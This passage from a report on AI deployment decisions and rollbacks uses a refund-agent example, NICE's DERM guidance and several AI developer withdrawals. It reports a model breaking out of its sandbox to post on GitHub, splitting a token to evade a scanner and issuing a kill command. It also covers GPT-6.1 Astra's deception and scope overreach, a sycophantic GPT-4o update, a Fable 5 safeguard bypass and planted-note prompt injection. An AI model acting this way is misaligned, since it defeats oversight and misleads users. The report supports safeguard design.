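To save effort on easy cases, Claxton and colleagues recommend answering the last questions, on whether research and approval are worth their costs, only if the earlier answers leave research as a serious option. They also suggest consulting an advisory committee of researchers, because the people who can judge a product's value may not know which study is feasible. The shop might ask a fraud investigator before requesting tests of how thieves would attack the agent.

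### NICE's categories and an AI tool for skin cancer

NICE now uses four categories that resemble this framework: a technology "can be used" routinely; it can be used for a limited period while evidence is collected; "more research is needed", and it should be used only in research; or it "should not be used". Before 2024, NICE used 33 different wordings for its recommendations.

NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* explains how committees decide whether a promising technology can be used while more evidence is gathered. The technology must plausibly meet a need and offer value for money, and the NHS must be able to manage the risks of using it. If early use would commit substantial irreversible costs, the committee should be more confident about value for money. The committee must also list the uncertainties that matter most to the later decision and that research can resolve,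 usually within three years.

NICE applied these categories to DERM, an AI tool that assesses images of suspicious skin lesions. NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024) called for more research before the NHS used DERM or a rival product. The final guidance, published in May 2025, allowed the NHS to use DERM while collecting evidence.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives some idea of how waiting for more evidence would affect patients. More than 650,000 people entered the urgent skin cancer pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them did not have cancer confirmed or ruled out within 28 days. The technology, DERM, could discharge about 30% of cases, freeing dermatologists to see other patients sooner. A dermatologist reviews any case in which DERM labels a lesion as cancer or pre-cancer.

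That review can catch false alarms, but not cancers that DERM labels as harmless. Daly, the chief executive of DERM's maker, says in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that NICE added a limit for people with the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, who should also see a dermatologist after DERM's assessment. For everyone else, the tool can work autonomously.

In the terms of the deployment matrix, NICE reduced the scope and requested evidence at the same time. The illustrative matrix might have led to a stricter decision, because a missed cancer is a severe harm and the matrix allows partial evidence in the high tier only if a safeguard blocks the harmful pathway. But the matrix leaves out the harm to people who face a long wait, which NICE's committee could weigh against the risk of missed cancers. Any matrix that grades only the harm a system could do can fairly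 be criticized for this omission.

Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI skin cancer detection system for NHS use* reports that the evidence period lasts three years, after which a committee will reconsider the tool. When NICE last reviewed the guidance, in March 2026, it updated the list of evidence needed and left the recommendations unchanged.

DERM's outcome was fairly unusual. *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, a conference abstract, examined 16 NICE guidance documents involving AI, some still in development. Ten restricted the AI to research because the evidence was insufficient.

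### What an evidence request should name

A usable request for more evidence specifies the claim, the test, the threshold, the tester, the deadline and what happens if nothing arrives. If the request is only "Please provide more safety evidence", the team can't tell when it has done enough. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, written for the skin cancer tools, includes some of these details. It identifies the gaps in the evidence and the real-world data needed for the next review, but leaves the detailed study protocol to others.

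The request below is invented. After the planted-note failures, the shop replaced the agent's model and now wants the new build to pay small refunds on its own. The claim about planted notes is unresolved again because the build is new.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision at stake | Whether the agent may pay refunds of up to $20 without a clerk, at 15 cases a day |
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of planted notes lead the agent to approve a wrongful refund |
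| Test | New notes in English and Spanish, using varied methods, in a sandbox copy of the build |
| Threshold | Wald's test with rates of 0.1% and 1% and 5% errors, up to 1,100 trials |
| Tester | A fraud investigator who did not build the agent |
| Deadline | 30 days |
| If nothing arrives | The shop rejects the request, and clerks keep approving every payment |

Naming the decision at stake keeps the shop from paying for tests out of habit. The notes must be new because engineers could have trained or adjusted the build to resist the old ones. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford made the same point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, after OpenAI held back a model in September 2026. He wants evidence that the improvement extends beyond the tests that exposed a problem, because better results on those tests don't necessarily mean that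 the underlying cause has gone.

The last row matters most if the system is already in use. Claxton and colleagues warn that NICE can't credibly threaten to withdraw an approved treatment just because the manufacturer hasn't done the promised research, since patients would suffer for the manufacturer's failure. They suggest contracts with enforceable penalties instead. NICE's early-use rules now permit use during the evidence period only while the planned evidence is being collected, but withdrawing a useful tool would still be hard.

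A shop can more easily withhold permission for the wider scope until the evidence arrives, so that it has no permission to revoke. If the agent must run at the wider scope to produce the evidence, the shop can set the permission to expire on the deadline and have clerks ready to take over.

The request should also bind the reviewer. If the team meets the threshold, the reviewer can't raise it without new information about the risk, and should decide by a stated date. Otherwise, a reviewer who doesn't want to refuse a colleague could keep asking for one more test, and the system would in effect be rejected without the team ever getting reasons it could challenge.

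Clear requests also influence what suppliers do before they apply. Claxton and colleagues argue that manufacturers can tell from a predictable policy which evidence to have ready at launch. A manufacturer could do the research early, accept use only in research at first, or lower its price. A lower price can make approval worthwhile sooner, but they point out that rejection or use only in research may be right even for a free product if its effectiveness or potential for harm is uncertain enough. A discount on the refund agent reduces what the shop pays the supplier but doesn't limit how much fraudsters can take.

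### Grounds for rejection

Rejection is justified if a rule prohibits the system, or if evidence contradicts a claim that the case for deployment relies on and that no proven safeguard can replace. It is also justified if a claim is unresolved and nobody can settle it on acceptable terms. For example, the only informative test might expose people to the severe harm in question or cost more than the system will ever earn, or the team might have missed its deadline without a good reason. In these cases, the record should state that the claim is still unresolved. If the reviewer records "unsafe" instead, later readers may think that a test found a fault, and the team may search for one that doesn't exist.

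A system can also be safe but not worth running. In Srivastava's synthetic example of a knowledge assistant for support staff, the assistant performs well and staff use it, but a controlled pilot shows that it loses about $162,000 a year, or about $100,000 at the favourable end of the estimate. His rules send it back for redesign, as further safety tests on the existing version would not have fixed this.

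A rejection, like an approval, applies to one configured system at one scope. The record should therefore state which change would justify a new application, such as a different model or a safeguard that stops wrongful refunds below the cap. If no change were required, the team could keep resubmitting the same build until a more lenient reviewer approved it.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

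On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, gives more detail from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the authorised task without checking with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

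The new model had improved in another respect. It was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. The two can conflict in a refund agent. If the payment server refuses a $500 refund, a lazy agent stops too soon, perhaps without telling the customer why. A persistent one might look for another way to pay, such as ten refunds of $50. A test that rewards only completed refunds would favour the persistent agent.

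In this report's terms, OpenAI rejected the model for public release because tests contradicted claims that the release depended on. The model's improved persistence didn't make up for this. More trials of the same model would have measured the faults more precisely but not removed them.

The two faults also make each other worse. A user can try to undo the damage when an agent exceeds its authority and reports this accurately, but may never learn of it if the agent's reports are unreliable too. Restrictions that depend on the model following instructions, or on users reading its account of its work, would therefore have been weak substitutes for rejecting the system. Limits enforced outside the model could still have worked for some customers, but a public release would have reached many who had no such limits in place.

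OpenAI also had less to lose by refusing deployment because a good alternative, GPT-6 Astra, was already available. The benefit of releasing the new model was only its improvement over Astra. In the payoff model, if that improvement were worth 0.1 instead of 1, full deployment would be better than refusal only if the added chance of serious harm were below 0.1%, instead of 1%.

The day after the decision, OpenAI introduced always-on agents called dots. The change log in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) describes them as powered by that earlier model. So refusing one version did not stop the company from launching a new product.

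GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, was a reasonable fallback on the points that GPT-6.1 failed. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. But according to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A reviewer who rejects a new version should therefore check the old one against the same claims, because the old one stays in use.

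Outsiders can't judge how close the decision was. The statement that CBS News published contains no failure rates or pass mark, and Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. He welcomed the refusal but argued that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported the refusal, but noted that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

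Press reports disagree on what kind of decision it was. Mint's headline called it a pause, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, called it a cancellation. If the model was paused, people waiting for it would expect the same model to return with better evidence, but if it was rejected, they should expect a changed model and new tests of the claims that failed.

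Baronchelli's research found that the behaviour of interacting agents can change with the size of the group, so tests of one agent can't always predict what many will do together. His comments suggest that if OpenAI wants to offer a repaired model as a swarm of agents, the request for more evidence should include a test of whether the swarm stays within its scope.

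## Rolling back a deployed system

Some faults appear only after launch, so an organisation needs to be able to roll a system back. A complete rollback has seven steps:

- Signal: someone notices a possible problem, such as a complaint or an odd total in the payment log.
- Trigger: the signal meets a condition that calls for action.
- Containment: staff stop the harm from spreading, often before they know its cause.
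- Fallback: they choose what will do the work in the meantime.
- Notice: they tell the people affected what has changed and what to check.
- Investigation: they look for the cause and for everything the fault touched.
- Return: they put the system back into service if it passes a test set for that purpose.

Containment comes before investigation because the harm continues while people search for its cause. For the refund agent, the shop can block all the agent's payments at the payment server and have clerks take over the queue. Engineers can then work out what happened without the shop losing more money. Notifying the people affected is the easiest step to forget. If the agent wrongly declined refunds for a week, the customers it turned down won't know to ask again unless the shop writes to them.

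### Releasing to a small share of users first

In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a few users and adds more only if the results are good. A fault then affects fewer people, and the team can roll back by returning those users to the old version, which is still running for everyone else.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* bases the first stage of deployment on what the agent can do. An agent that only reads and summarises can handle a share of real requests, but one that changes records or starts outside processes may need shadow mode or human approval. The agent must not modify itself during the trial, because staff would be watching a different version from the one that passed the tests.

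A small first stage is likely to miss rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 1,000 (an invented rate), there is only a 36% chance that it will appear at least once in the refund agent's pilot of 450 cases, but at 300 cases a day it would occur about twice a week. A stage can also be too short. If banks take two weeks to report fraud, a one-week stage gives the shop almost no information about fraud. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the release reaches everyone.

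### Triggers and false alarms

A team that waits for a problem before deciding what counts as serious will be under pressure to carry on, because it has already announced the release and customers are using it. The shop should set its triggers before launch and name someone with the authority to stop the agent. These invented triggers are for the agent that pays after approval, at 300 cases a day:

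| Signal | Trigger | Immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| Completed payment above the cap | One | The server refuses all the agent's payments |
| Customer data shown to the wrong person | One | Staff shut the agent down |
| Wrongful refunds found in a day | Four | The agent goes back to recommending refunds |
| Monitor loses contact with the payment log | 15 minutes | The server refuses payments until contact returns |

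One over-cap payment is enough to justify a rollback because it contradicts a claim the deployment relies on. The shop expects a few wrongful refunds below the cap even when everything works as planned, so one of those is not enough. In Srivastava's synthetic scenario, reviewers at this volume let through an average of 0.45 unsafe attempts a day (15% of three).

If these attempts arrive independently and the shop finds every wrongful refund the same day, the chance of four or more in one day is about 0.12%. A healthy agent would then cause a false alarm in about 3.5% of 30-day periods, compared with 28% if the trigger were three. The lower trigger would catch some real problems sooner, but staff who deal with many false alarms may start to ignore alarms.

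The shop might prefer to track an average, such as the share of customers who complain, and stop the agent when a 95% confidence interval no longer includes the normal rate. With a single check, a healthy agent has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. If the team checks after every new batch of data, that chance rises to about 19% over ten equal batches and 25% over twenty, because each check is another chance for random variation to move the interval away from the normal rate, and the team stops the agent the first time this happens. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm is practically certain eventually.

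*Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore requires either a method designed for repeated checks, such as Wald's sequential test, or a fixed operational limit, such as four wrongful refunds. A simpler method is to divide the acceptable chance of a false alarm among the checks. If each of 30 daily checks has a 0.17% chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm over the 30 days is at most about 5%. But the shop will react more slowly to a moderate but real fault.

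### Why return needs a different test

When a signal appears, the shop has to decide whether to keep exposing customers while it investigates. If clerks can handle the work, a pause of a few hours does little harm, so reasonable suspicion is enough to justify one. The shop needs evidence that the fault is gone before it brings the agent back, because restarting it exposes customers again to a system that may have failed.

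The measurement that triggered the withdrawal usually can't provide that evidence. A withdrawn agent makes no payments, so wrongful refunds fall to zero even if the fault remains. If the rule for return were "fewer than four wrongful refunds a day", the shop would restart the faulty agent the next morning.

After a repair, the affected claims also return to "unresolved". If a payment exceeded the cap, for example, the shop could require engineers to reproduce the failure and show that the new build blocks it. A tester who had no part in the repair would then try 299 new variants of the failure. If none produced a payment above the cap, the agent would restart at the first stage of release.

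A system stopped by a false alarm should return to service faster than one stopped for a real fault. If the investigation shows that the monitor counted the same refund four times, the evidence supporting the agent is still valid, and the shop can restart the unchanged build once it has fixed the monitor. Staff may hesitate to stop the agent if every stop could mean weeks of tests.

### Three withdrawals by AI developers

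OpenAI and Anthropic have described three withdrawals in some detail.

| Case | Trigger | Delay | Fallback | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Early use and user feedback | About three days to a first fix, and five to full rollback | The previous GPT-4o | None published for that update |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A US government order | Three days from release to order; suspended on the order's arrival | Anthropic's other models | A new classifier and commitments to the government |
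| OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026 | Incidents during internal use | Not published | Not named | New safeguards, tested on earlier incidents |

None of the accounts mentions a numerical trigger set before release.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions.

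Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". But its scores on standard tests were good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI went with these results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process included no test for it.

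The live comparison was a staged release that measured approval and usage, which were the wrong things to measure because people may well approve of flattery. The update's training shared this weakness because it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal against sycophancy. Including more users would have made the comparison's result more precise without revealing the problem.

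OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt change was sensible containment because it gave users some protection before the rollback was complete.

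OpenAI was late to tell users about the GPT‑4o update. It had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't actively announced it, so users who noticed a change had little to explain it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice about the rollback, said that users were back on an earlier version. According to the notice, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI said that for later updates it would add tests for sycophancy and offer some users an optional early trial. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even if the only evidence was qualitative. That rule would have given the testers' unease more weight, but a release process can't stop for every vague doubt. It could record such doubts and check how often they turn out to be right.

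### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, after US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop exporting Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 to any country and to cut off foreign nationals wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order didn't require the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

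In his letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two explanations are compatible, because a way around the safeguards would matter most if a hostile intelligence service had it.

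The dispute was over how serious the bypass was. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, suspending Fable 5 did little to limit attackers. That evidence comes from the company with the most to lose, although Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

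The legal basis was also in doubt. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used this power, which comes from a 2018 law. Other experts questioned whether it covers a model that people use remotely, since the company doesn't normally send the model itself abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

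Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government allowed a selected group to use Mythos 5. The group included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, about 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company committed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

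Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass shouldn't be enough to recall a widely used model. It argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so the same standard would stop almost every new release. This is a strong argument against rolling back a model over any bypass, but a weaker one if rollback is limited to bypasses that give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

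The company has since proposed scoring each bypass on four points:

- How much it adds to what existing tools can do.
- How many kinds of attack it works for.
- How little effort an attacker needs to use it.
- How easily someone could find it.

A shared scale could help a developer and a government agree on triggers in advance. The proposal calls for immediate mitigations in the most severe cases but doesn't say what score should lead to withdrawal.

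### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access to it. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub.

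In another task, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so approving actions one at a time didn't reliably protect the company.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, and the company paused access. It then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

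To decide whether the model could return, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved and reran them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed low in severity. The company then restored limited access under monitoring and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

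This is the right kind of return test, because it checks the failures that caused the withdrawal. But OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders can't calculate how often the safeguards might still fail. The model can also behave differently from run to run, so a replay without misconduct may mean that the safeguards worked, or only that the model happened to act differently that time. Running each situation many times with the old and the new safeguards would help tell these explanations apart.

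One of the missed actions also seems more serious than OpenAI rated it. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before taking effect. Because a time-out isn't a safeguard, reviewers should rate such an attempt by the damage it could have done.

### What rollback can't undo

A rollback changes what a system does next but doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the model's post on GitHub, but people had already read it. At least six later record-setting entries on the benchmark credited the post, and one entry that used its ideas came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The post contained only a better way to train a small language model. Leaked customer data could have spread just as easily, and a home address or medical history is much harder to change than a password.

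Published weights are the hardest release to roll back. The developer can remove its download page, but people who have copied the weights can keep running the model, share it or train away its safeguards. The developer can't contain the fault, move those users to an older version or make them install a repaired one. It can keep the ability to roll back for longer by first offering the model only through its own servers and publishing the weights after a period of live use. Problems discovered after publication will still come too late to change the release.

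A sent message is also hard to take back. If the refund agent wrongly tells 200 customers that their claims have failed, the shop can send corrections, but some customers may already have bought a replacement or complained to their bank. Completed payments can be just as hard to recover, so the shop could hold each refund for 24 hours before paying it. Staff could cancel most wrongful payments if they checked them during the hold, but honest customers would wait a day longer for their money.

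*Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends that teams identify irreversible actions before they enable an agent, and control those actions more strictly. For other actions, a team can prepare a compensating action, such as a second transaction that cancels the first. Teams also need to restore the agent's stored memory separately. Suppose a fraudster persuades the new version of a shop's agent to save a note that loyal customers need no proof of purchase. If the shop restores the old version but keeps the memory, the old version may follow the note too.

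### When the rollback itself does harm

The brokerage firm Knight Capital made a failure worse by removing new software. On 1 August 2012, its automated trading system sent millions of unintended orders to the US stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order settling the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

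Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers in stages, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders for a new trading programme arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and nobody had retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders that the market had already filled.

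While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers still had the old function, so they began to fail in the same way as the eighth. The SEC states that this "worsened the problem".

The earlier version had become dangerous because the orders reaching it had changed. The shop could have the same problem if it restored an old refund agent but kept a new payment tool. If the old agent wrote amounts in cents and the new tool read them as dollars, every $50 refund would become a request for $5,000. The server cap would stop these payments, but customers would not get their refunds.

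Knight should have disconnected the router from the market before looking for the cause, but its staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. They had also missed an earlier warning. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The staged installation hadn't helped either, because the orders that exposed the fault didn't start until the new trading programme did.

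Withdrawal can also hurt people who depend on a system that works for them. Security teams use models like Fable 5 to find and fix flaws, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift its restrictions. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

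The refund shop would face a simpler problem. If it handled 1,644 cases a day and clerks could process only 600 without the agent, suspending the agent for 18 days would leave a backlog of 18,792 cases. The shop should decide beforehand which cases clerks would handle first, and check that enough clerks still know how to do the work.

### Who can order a withdrawal in the EU

The EU AI Act divides the power to roll back a deployed system between the European Commission and national authorities. For general-purpose models, *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can hold a structured dialogue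 with the provider before any request. Article 101 allows fines for providers that don't comply with a request.

Article 79 lets national market surveillance authorities require operators to correct, withdraw or recall AI systems, including high-risk ones, that break the rules. Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them for problems after sale under a written plan, a duty included in *CHAPTER IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's reproduction of this part of the Act. The main duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet, so authorities have had little occasion to order withdrawals for breaching those duties.

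These articles show that the powers exist, but not that anyone has used them. None of the three withdrawals above relied on them, since OpenAI decided on two itself and the US government ordered the third.

### When a rollback plan counts as a safeguard

A rollback reduces risk only if it is faster than the harm. In *R-BED*, Srivastava asks whether a named owner would learn of a harmful effect early enough to act before the damage exceeds what the organisation can tolerate. For the refund agent, the loss before containment is roughly

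loss per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to stop)

In the earlier case, fraudsters share a successful wording and all 1,644 of a day's cases are false claims of $200, so the shop loses $13,700 an hour. If it can absorb $50,000 from one incident (an invented limit), it has about 3.6 hours to complete all three steps. A switch that stops the agent within five minutes won't help if staff find the losses only when they reconcile the payments the next morning. The shop needs to detect the losses sooner or slow them with a limit on total refunds set before release.

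Knight lost about $10 million a minute during the failure, too fast for people to diagnose the fault and agree on a response, so it needed an automatic stop. But its main monitoring tool relied on someone watching a screen that lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the trading limits.

The shop can find out how fast its rollback is only by rehearsing it. Someone should create a harmless version of the failure without warning, both during office hours and at night or on a weekend, and measure the time until the last payment stops. Staff should then do real work on the fallback for a few hours, with the current tools and a restored copy of the agent's memory. On Srivastava's scale for safeguards, an unrehearsed plan can't rate higher than a design review. Supporting a 90% success rate would take 29 clean drills, each finished within 3.6 hours, and the shop should repeat them after any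 major change to the agent or its tools.

If rollback takes too long in drills to prevent the harm, or nobody has run the drills, the shop should not count the rollback plan as reducing the risk when it estimates residual risk. It should set the agent's scope as if it couldn't withdraw the agent in time.

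## Strict and permissive thresholds

Every evidence grade depends on a pass mark, such as the 10% ceiling for over-cap refunds. A stricter pass mark causes fewer false releases but more false restrictions. It takes many decisions to tell whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

### One hundred systems

In an invented example, a retailer reviews 100 proposed AI systems, 10 of which are unsafe. A strict test stops 95% of the unsafe systems and 30% of the safe ones. A permissive test stops 70% of the unsafe systems and 5% of the safe ones.

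| Result | Strict test | Permissive test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems stopped | 9.5 | 7 |
| False releases | 0.5 | 3 |
| Safe systems released | 63 | 85.5 |
| False restrictions | 27 | 4.5 |

The strict test prevents 2.5 false releases but causes 22.5 more false restrictions. It is worth using if a false release does more than nine times as much harm as a false restriction. About three-quarters of the systems it stops are safe, mostly because there are so many safe systems.

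The strict test stops an extra 25% of the unsafe systems and an extra 25% of the safe ones. The two 25% figures cancel, so the break-even cost ratio is (1 − *u*)/*u*, where *u* is the share of systems that are unsafe.

| Unsafe systems per 100 | False releases prevented | False restrictions added | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 24.75 | 99 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 23.75 | 19 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 9 |
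| 25 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 3 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1 |

If the retailer buys from suppliers whose systems are almost always safe, most of the systems the strict test holds back will be safe ones. If half the proposals are unsafe, the strict test is the better choice whenever releasing an unsafe system is worse than holding back a safe one.

### Why each tier needs its own threshold

The retailer could also release every system without testing, or refuse them all. The next table gives the total cost of each policy for 100 systems, 10 of them unsafe, with the cost of one false restriction set to 1. It excludes the cost of testing.

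| Tier and cost of a false release | Release all | Permissive | Strict | Refuse all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 2 | 20 | 10.5 | 28 | 90 |
| Medium, 20 | 200 | 64.5 | 37 | 90 |
| High, 200 | 2,000 | 604.5 | 127 | 90 |

Using the best policy in each tier costs 137.5 in total, compared with 192 for the strict test everywhere and 679.5 for the permissive test everywhere. In the high tier, refusing every system costs the least of the four policies because missing one unsafe system in 20 is too expensive, so the retailer needs a test that misses fewer.

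The strict and permissive tests could be a single test with two thresholds. Suppose each system gets a danger score, the scores of safe and unsafe systems follow bell curves of equal width, and the averages lie 2.17 standard deviations apart. One threshold then gives exactly the strict test's error rates, and a higher one gives the permissive test's. A threshold halfway between the two averages stops 86% of unsafe systems and 14% of safe ones. If a false release is nine times as bad as a false restriction, the strict and permissive thresholds each give a loss of 31.5, while the halfway threshold gives a loss of only 25. When two thresholds look equally good, the retailer should try one between them.

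Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A test that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones can reduce both. If a new test stopped 95% of unsafe systems and only 5% of safe ones, the medium-tier cost would fall from 37 to 14.5, so the retailer should be willing to pay up to the value of 22.5 false restrictions for it. The retailer could improve its test by running more trials or by checking the payment ledger instead of the agent's own report.

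### Drug trials and the severity of disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug trials should be for 25 leading causes of death in the US. The usual threshold allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They chose the threshold and number of patients that would minimise the expected harm to health.

They scored the harm from both errors on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Wrongly approving a drug does each patient 0.07 of harm, the average severity of side effects from medical treatment. The harm from wrongly rejecting one is the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. They also counted the harm to trial patients who take a useless drug, and the delay to everyone else while a trial of a useful drug continues. They assumed that each drug had a 50% chance of working before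 its trial began.

For a given number of patients, the best cut-off is

λ = *d*/2 − ln(*c*)/*d*

Here *d* is how far an effective drug moves the trial result, in standard errors, and *c* is how many times worse a wrong rejection is than a wrong approval. If the two errors are equally bad, ln(*c*) is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the results expected from a useless drug and an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, *c* is about 10 and *d* about 2.8, so the cut-off falls to about 0.6. A useless drug's result would exceed that about 28% of the time.

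| Disease | Severity | Best rate of false approval | Patients in each arm of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The journal version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal significance thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this reckoning, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too permissive for prostate cancer.

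The exact percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the optimal false approval rate would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. The calculation also counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from a wrong rejection, though most effective drugs relieve only part of it, so the thresholds for severe diseases seem too permissive. The ranking is more believable than the percentages because it depends only on the premise that rejecting a useful drug does more harm when patients are sicker.

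A threshold should account for both the harm of releasing an unsafe AI system and the harm of restricting a safe one. A risk tier measures only the first. In medicine, the severity of a disease is a measure of the second, because wrongly withholding a treatment does more harm when the disease is severe. Two AI systems in the same tier may therefore deserve different pass marks if people can easily do without one but not the other.

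### Driverless cars, forecast and record

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, simulated 500 futures to compare early and late releases of driverless cars. An early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

In one pair of scenarios, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead wait for nearly perfect cars, sales start in 2040 and the cars save 580,000 lives, even though buyers then adopt them faster.

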